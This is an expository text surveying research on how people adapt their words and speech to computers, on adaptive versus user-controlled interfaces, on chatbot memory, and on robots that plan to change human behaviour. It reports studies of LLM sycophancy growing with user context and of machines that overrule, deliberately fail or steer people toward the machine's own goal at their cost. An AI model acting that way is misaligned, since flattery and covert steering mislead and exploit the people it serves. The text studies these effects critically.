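The baseline matters because a traveler who put "itinerary" in 40 percent of all replies would have the same reuse rate but a score of zero.

Even a positive score can be misleading, since both sides may say "itinerary" just because they are discussing the schedule. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting function words, such as pronouns and articles, which depend less on the topic. In an experiment, they can avoid it by randomly choosing which of two synonyms the machine uses.

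### Reusing a computer's words

*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments in which people played a picture-naming game with an unseen partner. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer. For both groups, the partner was a program that gave the same scripted answers.

In one version of the experiment, people named an object twice, for example as a "bench", and saw on screen that their partner had understood. The partner then called it a "seat". When people had to name the object again, they switched to the partner's word 67 percent of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, but only 15 percent if they thought it was a person.

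Another experiment changed only the computer's start-up screen. Some people saw a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw an "Advanced version" with the current year. People who saw the basic version reused the computer's words more. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern across five experiments with text and speech.

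People seem to have been trying to make themselves understood. Politeness is a less likely explanation, because they had no obvious reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person. Their beliefs about computers were also hard to change. After seeing that their partner understood them, people stopped the extra repetition if they thought the partner was a non-native speaker of English, but not if they thought it was a computer.

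People also copied the grammar of their partner's sentences. When their own sentence used a different verb from their partner's, they copied the grammar equally whether they believed the partner was a computer or a person. Branigan and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which reading a construction makes it easier to produce soon afterward.

### Speaking to voice assistants

People change their pronunciation for machines too. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (2024), Cohn, Barreda and colleagues had adults and children aged 7 to 12 talk to an Amazon Alexa speaker and to a human experimenter. Both partners asked the same questions and made the same staged mistakes.

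Children and adults both spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa. Children raised their pitch more, especially after Alexa misheard them. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether Alexa seemed like a real person, so the researchers think the children were responding to their experience of being misunderstood.

Some of this effort may be unnecessary. People continued to speak more slowly to Alexa even after it had recognized their words correctly. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* found that Alexa recognized fast speech less accurately than speech at a normal speed. That is a reason not to rush, but it doesn't show that speaking more slowly than normal helps.

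### Whether the pattern holds with fluent models

People no longer seem to repeat a modern chatbot's words much more than they would repeat a person's. Blevins compared real conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with two collections of conversations between people. The table shows average scores for English, in percentage points.

| Whose replies | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People talking to ChatGPT | 3.5 | 14.1 |
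| ChatGPT talking to people | 6.8 | 44.2 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| People in technical support chats | 2.0 to 2.2 | 10.3 to 10.4 |

In all eight languages that Blevins studied, ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it. But the conversations with ChatGPT covered different tasks from the conversations between people, so comparing the two gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only what people believe about their partner.

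Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, argue that people adapted more to computers because they thought computers were poor at language. If so, the extra adaptation should fade as that belief fades. They cite a 2025 experiment by Li in which people copied a partner's sentence structure less when they thought the partner was artificial. Rerunning the bench-and-seat game with a current chatbot would test more directly whether the extra adaptation has faded.

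Users may also adapt gradually. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found that in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, users' pronoun use became slightly more like the model's over ten turns. This was partly because users said "I" less often as the conversation went on. People do the same in phone calls with each other, so the decline may not be a response to the AI.

People can write differently to chatbots than to other people even when repetition scores are similar. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar than messages to AI assistants.

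People and models can also fail to develop a shared vocabulary. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing ambiguous figures made from simple shapes so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each figure came up five times. By the end, pairs of people had cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 and picked the right figure 93 percent of the time. People paired with GPT-5 still used about 30 words, and those pairs picked the right figure about 70 percent of the time.

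The researchers also measured the overlap between successive descriptions of a figure by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words in the two combined. Overlap reached 0.43 for pairs of people but only 0.3 for people with GPT-5. People tended to use comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list shapes. Instructions to use short comparisons made GPT-5's descriptions more concise, but people paired with GPT-5 were still less accurate and had less overlap than pairs of people.

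GPT-5 contributed to this failure. Without the extra instructions, it was no more likely to repeat wording that had worked with a human partner than wording that had failed.

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

A person may use a chatbot's words during a conversation and then drop them. The best evidence that some words last longer comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which now includes data up to April 2026. The researchers had GPT models polish human-written texts and identified the words the models added most often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast".

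Written text is poor evidence that someone's vocabulary has changed, because the person may have pasted in the words. The researchers therefore searched 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation.

They used a synthetic control to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of other words that the models neither favored nor avoided, and whose combined use closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the use of "delve" and that of the mix after the release.

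In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44 percent above its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63). The rise was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, though the result for education was less certain. Use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the control, by 15 percent in science and technology podcasts and by 35 percent in a general sample. By then, many people saw "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

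### Separating the models' influence from ordinary language change

Words become more common for many reasons, one of which is that people have something new to talk about. "Pandemic" spread because there was a pandemic, and "prompt" spread because people began writing prompts. This doesn't explain the spread of "delve", which doesn't refer to anything new.

Yakura and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT had picked up words that were already becoming fashionable. They repeated their analysis with 28 false release dates, each more than 18 months before the real one, and found essentially no acceleration in the use of the models' favorite words. After the real release, the increase was largest for the words that the models favored most. Among the top 36 words, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly became less common.

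This is strong evidence that language models affected speech, but it doesn't show how. A podcast host could have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it, or from another host.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether a chatbot's word choices directly influence people's own. Each person played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two randomly chosen synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human player. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

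The gap of about 35 points doesn't measure the increase over a person's normal use, because hearing "mug" may make people say "mug" more and "cup" less. When participants later chose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, 13 points above an even split. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show whether the habit would last for months.

### Writing suggestions and Western style

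A writing assistant can influence a person's style as well as their choice of individual words. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about their own cultures with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western and less distinctive, and saved them less effort than they saved Americans.

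The effect applies to writing done with the assistant. To show that people had adopted the style themselves, researchers would need to test them again later without suggestions. But the effect matters even if it disappears when the assistant is off, because many people now write with one on.

### Who has to change most

Speech recognition burdens some users more than others. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

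In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found error rates about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of recordings of Black speakers and fewer than 2 percent of recordings of white speakers. The gap was larger for people who used more African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation.

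Those systems are now old, but later research also found a gap. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognition on patients talking with nurses in home healthcare. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median error rate was 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results because the recordings were different.

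Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. Of these, 28 said they had changed how they spoke to be understood. One spoke more clearly and avoided slang. Another objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am". Twenty said making these changes bothered them, and 16 felt frustrated.

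The researchers chose people who thought the errors were due to how they spoke, so 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African Americans in general. The study also had no comparison group of white users. It is better evidence of what the extra effort feels like than of how common it is. Whether it is fair to expect this effort is a [separate question](#).

### What designers can do

Designers of voice systems should test them on several dialects and report the results for each. They should also report how often a transcript is too poor to use, because an average can hide a group for whom the system barely works. The test recordings should include people speaking as they normally do. Logs from existing users can make a system look better than it is, because some users have already changed their speech and others have stopped using it.

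Mengesha and colleagues recommend training on more varied data, building models that learn an individual's speech, making errors easier to correct, and involving African American communities early in development. After an assistant called the wrong person, one participant suggested the simpler fix of having it say the name aloud before dialing.

A writing assistant could offer suggestions in several styles, including some based on the user's own earlier writing. But suggestions from the same model may differ in wording and still all sound American. Designers can check for this by comparing whether people from different countries write more alike with the suggestions than without them.

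They should also avoid rewarding a single style during training. If the people who rate a model's answers consistently prefer polished American business English, the model will probably learn to write that way for everyone. Raters from different backgrounds could instead judge whether a text suits its writer and audience. Removing individual words is not enough, since a model that stops using "delve" may overuse another word.

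## Choosing whether the system or the user controls adaptation

If a writing assistant has several styles, its designers could fix one for everyone or let each user pick one in the settings. The assistant could also suggest a change and wait for approval, or switch styles by itself. Researchers call a design mixed-initiative when the system and the user share control, as when the assistant suggests a change and the user approves it.

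### What each choice asks of the user

| Design | Effort | Predictability | Skill and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No setup, but users have to work around a poor fit | High | Practice pays off because nothing moves |
| Adaptable | Users must notice a need, find the setting and keep it up to date | High, since users make the changes | Users learn what the options are |
| Suggests changes | One small decision per suggestion | Fairly high | Suggestions can teach users about options, but frequent ones invite approval without reading |
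| Adaptive | Little when the system is right, more when users have to undo a change | Lower | Users may lose track of what the system is doing |

A fixed system works well only if one setting suits the whole job. In a driving simulator study, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, people drove with two fixed settings for how strongly the car responded to the steering wheel. The stronger response took more effort and led to poorer lane-keeping on straight roads, while the weaker one did worse in curves. Either the driver or the car had to switch between the settings to get the advantages of both.

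When users control adaptation, many never change anything. Those who do customize their software often don't customize it again when their work changes.

### Three menus compared

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested 27 students on three versions of a split menu, which shows four items above a dividing line and the rest below. In the static version, the top four were the items each student would need most often, which the researchers knew in advance. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty and students filled it by clicking arrows. In the adaptive version, an algorithm kept two frequently used and two recently used items at the top, and could swap one after every selection.

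The researchers took the sequence of selections from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word and disguised the menu names, so that "File, New" became "Cities, Paris". With each menu, students made the same 200 selections twice. They could customize the adaptable menu during the break between rounds. The table shows average times for the second round.

| Menu | All 27 students | The 22 who customized properly |
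|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds |

The static menu beat the adaptive one whatever order students used them in. The adaptable menu also beat the adaptive one and roughly matched the static one, except among students who used it first. Four of the five students who didn't customize properly were in that group. Students who used it later had already used a menu with helpful items at the top, so they knew what to aim for. Findlater and McGrenere conclude that designers should show users an example of a well-customized menu, because easy controls are not enough.

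The static menu was designed with knowledge of the user's next 200 selections, which designers rarely have. Students who customized their menus by hand did just as well, which is impressive. But customizing took an average of 142 seconds, which the timed rounds did not include. These students saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need about 1,100 selections to make up that time, or about five months at the office assistant's pace.

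Students liked having control anyway. Fifteen preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, although the timings didn't show this.

### Copying a button instead of moving it

Menus that rearrange themselves have a poor record. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people did some tasks with fixed menus and others with menus that kept the most frequently selected items at the top. According to *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006), people were slower with the changing menus, found them disorienting and strongly preferred the fixed ones.

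Gajos and colleagues built three adaptive versions of Word's toolbars. One copied useful buttons onto an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were. Another moved buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed neighboring buttons aside. The third highlighted useful buttons in magenta. Twenty-six people tried the versions on realistic editing tasks and rated the copying version higher than both highlighting and no adaptation. Their working times varied too much to show which version was fastest.

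Eight expert users then clicked specified buttons as quickly as they could. They were reliably faster with copied buttons than with unchanged toolbars, and only marginally faster with moved ones (*p* = 0.073). Findlater and Gajos (2009) later wrote in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* that copying was faster than moving, but the difference was not significant in the 2006 experiment. Moving should have saved more clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. The researchers suspect that copying did well because it left the familiar parts of the screen unchanged.

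### Accuracy and predictability

A designer may have to choose between a simple rule that users can follow and a more accurate algorithm that they can't. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied predictability and accuracy separately. They added an extra toolbar that contained the button people needed either 50 or 70 percent of the time. In the predictable versions, the toolbar always showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable versions, its contents changed at random, but the researchers arranged the sequence to give the intended accuracy. All 23 participants used all four versions.

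| Toolbar | Time for the task | Used when it had the right button | Felt in control (1 to 7) | Frustrating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 5.05 | 2.73 |

Higher accuracy made people faster and more willing to use the toolbar, while predictability did neither. Accuracy and predictability both made people feel more in control. Eye tracking on some participants suggests that predictability had a smaller benefit that did not show up in the timings. When the toolbar was predictable, people looked at it and failed to find their button 34 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when it was random.

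This seems to conflict with the advice from Bansal and colleagues that a slightly less accurate AI can be better if people can learn when it fails. The difference is probably in how much harm a mistake does. Someone who doesn't find a button on the extra toolbar notices at once and looks elsewhere. Someone who accepts wrong advice about a defective part may find out only after losing money, so knowing in advance when the advice will be wrong is much more useful.

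### When a change is worth making

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for deciding when software should act without being asked. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

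Under Horvitz's rule, the software should act only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

Here *p* is the probability that the user wants the action. The benefit is how much better off the user is if the software does something they wanted, and the cost is how much worse off they are if it does something they didn't want. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

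*p*\* = cost / (benefit + cost)

Suppose that a correct change to a menu saves 0.6 seconds and a wrong one adds 0.9. The break-even probability is 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), so more than 60 percent of changes must be correct to save time on average. Each change saves an average of 0.15 seconds if 70 percent are correct, but adds 0.15 seconds if only 50 percent are.

Asking takes a little time whether or not the guess is right. If a suggestion takes 0.2 seconds to read and answer, a correct one saves 0.4 seconds overall and a wrong one loses 0.2. Asking is then better than doing nothing when the guess is more than 33 percent likely to be right, and acting without asking is best above 78 percent, so a system that followed the rule would make suggestions between those two points.

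The break-even point depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating, so the software should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. LookOut also waited longer after a user opened a long message, because users took more time to read those before scheduling anything. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, which was less helpful than showing the right day but much less trouble than showing the wrong one. Users could set the thresholds for asking and acting, which gave them some control over an otherwise adaptive system.

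### What the sum leaves out

Adding up the seconds for each selection separately leaves out the fact that people learn where things are. Suppose practice with a menu that never changed would have made every selection 0.3 seconds faster. Compared with that menu, a correct change saves only 0.3 seconds and a wrong one adds 1.2 seconds, so the adaptive menu has to be right more than 80 percent of the time to save time overall. A short experiment with beginners won't measure this loss because nobody has had time to memorize the layout.

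Adaptation can also hide features. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which highly accurate adaptive menus made people more efficient but less aware of the items they hadn't used. In a follow-up, high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. This matters more for a programming tool that people expect to master than for a tax form they fill in once a year.

How often the system changes may matter as much as how well it predicts the user's choices. An early split menu that adapted once per session gave good results, while Findlater and McGrenere's, which could change after every selection, gave poor ones. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

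One way to limit the disruption is to adapt a system once, at the start. The SUPPLE system measured people's motor abilities, then adjusted the size and layout of the controls. In a test with 17 people, those with motor impairments were faster and more accurate with the version adjusted for them and strongly preferred it. People without impairments were also faster, but they preferred the look of the original.

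Horvitz's rule looks at what the user wants now, while some newer systems also [predict how the user will change](#) in response.

### Automation in cockpits and control rooms

In a cockpit, a badly timed change can have far worse consequences than a one-second delay. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, describes an ordinary autopilot as static automation. The pilot can switch it on and off, but it doesn't respond to the pilot's workload. With adaptable automation, the pilot chooses how much help to get, which adds another task just when the pilot is overloaded. Adaptive automation removes that task by taking on more work when the pilot is busy. It can also hand work back during quiet periods to keep the pilot alert.

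To do this, the system needs a trigger. It could respond to an event such as an engine fault, to the pilot's mistakes, or to signs of workload in the pilot's heartbeat, brain activity or eye movements. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* used electrical signals from the brain as the trigger in air traffic control.

Better sensors alone can't determine when the system should step in. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* argues that a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a mental state, predict harm or justify an intervention. For example, a racing heart could mean that a pilot is overloaded, or excited and coping well. Even when the system correctly detects overload, helping now may make it harder for the pilot to take over later. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*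 cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at resuming manual control.

### Delegation by playbook

Adaptable automation would burden the user less if one short command could set up a lot of it. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed copying sports teams, where each player knows what to do from the name of a play. The operator and the software share a set of named tasks, each made up of smaller tasks, and the operator can delegate at any level.

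*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", in which an uncrewed aircraft flies close to a target and photographs it. An operator with little time can call the whole play and let the software choose an aircraft and plan the route. An operator who cares about the route can give the aircraft one waypoint at a time.

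Miller also separates the size of the task from the authority that comes with it:

| Authority | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report |
| Override | Act unless the operator steps in |
| Approval | Make a plan, but wait for approval before acting |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan and leave the operator to choose who carries it out |
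| Monitor | Comment on the operator's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

The software can have different levels of authority over different parts of a play. For instance, it could choose the route on its own but need approval for the choice of aircraft. The operator can also limit the resources the software uses, just as a manager might let an assistant book travel up to a certain price.

Experiments with simulated robots gave the idea some early support. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people used plays, manual waypoints or both to supervise up to eight robots in a game of capture the flag. In a later study by Calhoun and colleagues, pilots could switch between four modes, from manual control to high-level plays. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the results were promising, but the pilots wanted to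 mix modes within a single task.

### Whether the person or the machine should switch

Few experiments compare the two kinds of control directly. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) summarizes work by Sauer and colleagues, who found no clear advantage for either in performance on the main task. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation used more active strategies and felt more confident. Automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased people's workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand.

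Johnson's own meta-analysis of 35 studies compares automation that changed during use with static automation or manual control. Changing automation reduced workload (*g* = 0.50, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75) and improved performance (*g* = 0.35, 0.10 to 0.60). But these averages combine studies in which the system changed the automation with studies in which the user did, and Johnson gives no figure comparing the two. The reference list also omits some of the studies discussed in the text, which makes the results hard to check. The results modestly support varying the level of automation, but they don't show whether the system or the user should control it.

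None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two tested people's manual performance afterward. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

More choice is not always useful, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated system showed about its reasoning. People used the automation more accurately when it showed more information, but letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting. When one setting is better for nearly everyone, designers can make it the default.

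### Chatbots that remember their users

A chatbot can offer most of these arrangements at once. ChatGPT is adaptable because users can write standing instructions for it. It is also adaptive because its memory feature uses earlier conversations to change its answers without the user asking. A temporary chat doesn't use memory, so it is closer to a fixed system.

Memory saves effort, since the manager of the dental clinic would not have to explain again that speech software reads the phone messages aloud. But a chatbot's users can't see most of what memory changes. They would notice if a button moved, but when an old conversation changes an answer, they never see the answer they would otherwise have got. So they get little of the feedback that helped people judge whether the extra toolbar in Word was worth using.

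A model that knows a user's opinions may also agree with them more often. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. This context tended to make the models more sycophantic, and stored user profiles caused the largest increases. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was synthetic, so knowledge of the user can't be the whole explanation. In 2025, after withdrawing an unusually flattering [update for all users](#), OpenAI said that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

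Horvitz's rule suggests treating different uses of memory differently. Remembering that someone likes short answers saves effort, and a mistake does little harm and is easy to spot. But if a chatbot remembers that someone suspects they have a particular illness and lets that shape a medical answer, it could do serious harm without their noticing. A chatbot could apply remembered format preferences automatically, and ask before using remembered beliefs to answer a factual question.

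ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories or turn memory off. Deleting a memory does not delete the conversation it came from, so someone who wants the information gone has to delete both. When a question is important, users can also test whether memory is affecting the answer by asking the question several times with memory on and several times in a temporary chat. A consistent difference would suggest that it is, while a single difference could be chance.

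Language models can now also build a small interface for a single request, such as a page with sliders for comparing mortgages. This can fit the task much better than a general-purpose menu, but the next request may produce a different layout. The menu experiments suggest that a changing layout matters little for a mortgage comparison someone makes once, but more for a report they prepare every week. For repeated work, the product could save a layout the user likes and change it only when asked.

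## Building machines that plan for a person's adaptation

LookOut decided whether to open the calendar by estimating what the user wanted at that moment. Some newer machines also predict how people will change in response to them, and choose their actions partly to cause those changes. A robot that plans this way can lead someone to a better way of doing a job, but the same method works just as well when the robot's goal is bad for the person.

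### Estimating whether a person will switch

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm designed to decide when to lead and when to follow. A person might use a joystick to guide the arm as it clears two bottles off a table. Suppose the person steers toward the left bottle, but the robot's software rates the right one as the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. Only the arm can move the bottles, so software that considered only the result would ignore the joystick. People may lose trust in such a robot and stop using it.

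The researchers describe each person by a number, *α*, which they call adaptability. When the person and the robot are heading for different bottles, *α* is the probability that the person switches to the robot's choice at each step. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at once.

People have to work out the robot's plan from how the arm moves. Moving straight ahead could be a step toward either bottle, while moving right reveals the plan. The model therefore weights the chance of switching by how likely each plan looks to the person. It also assumes that people remember only the last few moves. In this task, a memory of one move was enough, because most people who switched were reacting to the arm's last move.

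The robot doesn't know *α* in advance, so it starts with a probability for each of five possible values and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose that all five start out equally likely, and that the arm clearly moves right while the person keeps pushing left. The chance of the person doing this is 1 − *α*, so low values of *α* become more likely:

| Value of *α* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
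| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After the person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The average estimate of *α* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. If the person had switched at the first step, the estimate would have risen to 0.75. This example assumes the joystick shows exactly which bottle the person wants. Real users overshoot and correct themselves, so the robot has to estimate the person's goal and *α* together.

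*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes how the arm tests the person with its first move. It goes straight ahead, which commits it to neither bottle, and the software checks whether the person follows or keeps pushing left. The same group has had people and robots [swap roles during practice](#).

### When insisting is worth it

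To give the person's wishes some weight, the researchers subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each step on which the person and robot disagree. The penalty is smaller when the arm's movements leave the person unsure whether they disagree.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that the robot's goal is worth 20, the person's goal is worth 10, and each step of disagreement costs 2. If the robot insists until the person switches, the disagreement lasts 1/*α* steps on average, so it costs 2/*α*. Insisting is better than giving in when

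20 − 2/*α* > 10

which means when *α* is above 0.2. With someone whose *α* is 0.5, insisting is worth 16 on average. With someone whose *α* is 0.1, it is worth nothing, so the robot should go for the bottle that the person wants.

The real robot solves a harder problem because it has to learn *α* as it goes. It can be worthwhile for the robot to insist for a step or two to find out how the person reacts, and then give in.

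The bottle task also ends when the arm reaches a bottle, whether or not the person agrees. In the researchers' simulations, this meant that the robot didn't give in to some users who would never switch, although it was supposed to. These users happened to start by moving forward. By the time the software had identified them as stubborn, the arm was already close to the robot's bottle and kept going, because a few more penalties would lower its score less than turning back.

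When both partners move the same object, such as a table, the robot needs no penalty for overruling the person. If they pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so a robot that ignores its partner can't finish the task. With the joystick, only the penalty stops the robot from overruling everyone, and its effect depends on the other numbers in the model. In the simplified case, if the designer valued the robot's goal at 110 instead of 20, insisting would be worthwhile with anyone whose *α* was above 0.02.

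### How people responded to the robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the arm with 51 people. Each person chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's goal. They valued the robot's goal at 11 and the person's at 10, and set the penalty at 0.32. One group used a robot that always went to its own goal, another used one that always helped with the person's choice, and the third used the one that estimated *α*. Everyone did the task three times.

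Of the 16 people whose robot estimated *α*, 12 went along with its choice at least once, and 9 did so in the final round. Only 2 of the 17 people with the helpful robot changed bottles, so people were not just trying the other bottle for variety. People rated their trust in the robot that estimated *α* at 3.94 out of 5, which was reliably higher than for the robot that always got its way (*p* = 0.010) and not clearly different from the rating for the helpful one.

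The performance result is less impressive than it sounds, since performance meant how often the arm reached the robot's bottle, and that bottle was better only because the researchers had given it an extra point. People gave up a choice that probably mattered little to them, and they might be less willing to give up one about their medication or their route home.

The comparison of trust also has two weaknesses. The researchers told two of the groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention telling this to the group whose robot never followed them, and an unexpected refusal could lower trust by itself. The groups were too small to show that people trusted the robot that sometimes led them as much as the one that always helped.

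A robot can also ask people to follow its plan. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment in which people worked with a robot to carry a table out of a room. The job goes better when the robot faces the door, because its sensors can then find the exit. When the robot showed its preference only by turning the table, 60 percent of people switched to its plan. Everyone switched when it could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and trust in the robot was about the same.

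The robot's statement that it knew the best way to do the task was less persuasive than its direct request, because many participants doubted the statement and had no way to check it. The request was also more open than a push on the table, because people understood the request and could refuse it.

People may also resist a robot's plan because they misjudge what it can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot that plans for this by deciding when to take actions that reveal its capabilities. Such a robot may even fail on purpose. One harmless failure could teach a user where the robot's error boundary is before anything important depends on it, although the tactic sounds manipulative.

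### The cost games

The person and the robot arm wanted the table cleared, even if they disagreed about how. In the games that Chasnov and colleagues designed, the person and the machine had different goals. The person set a number, *h*, the machine set a hidden number, *m*, and a bar showed the person's cost:

½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

The machine's cost was ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*². The person's cost is 0 only when *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.7. The machine's cost is 0 only when both numbers are 0, so the person and the machine can't both get their best result.

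At the Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing alone, while at the Stackelberg equilibrium, the person leads and the machine reacts. Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 people each, and the machine learned differently in each. The table shows the outcomes the theory predicts and the costs from the two formulas.

| Machine's behavior | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
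|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still (Nash) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Follows the person at once (Stackelberg, person leads) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person responds | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Steers the person | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first experiment varied only the machine's speed. If *m* stays at −0.2, the person does best by also choosing −0.2, at a cost of 0.144. A very fast machine matches the person's number, so *m* equals *h* and the person's cost simplifies to 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096. This cost is lowest, at 0.080, when *h* is 0.2.

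In the steering experiment, the machine set *m* to a multiple of *h*, starting with a multiple of 1. If it tries 0.9 instead, its cost drops from 0.020 to about 0.014 once the person has adjusted, while the person's cost rises from 0.080 to about 0.085. The machine keeps changes that lower its own cost, so the multiple continues to fall. When it reaches 5/11, the terms that gave the person a reason to move *h* away from 0 cancel out, and the person's cost becomes about 0.397*h*² + 0.096. The person's best choice is then *h* = 0, where the machine's cost is also 0.

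People behaved much as the theory predicts. By the end, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although the multiples had not settled at exactly 5/11. The participants could see only their own bar, so they couldn't tell from the screen that a different machine would have let them do better.

Whether steering harmed the people depends on which alternative it is compared with. Their cost of 0.096 was worse than the 0.080 they could get from a machine that followed them, but better than the 0.144 they would get from one that stayed still. A company could therefore cite accurate figures to claim that its system helps people, and a critic could do the same to claim that it exploits them.

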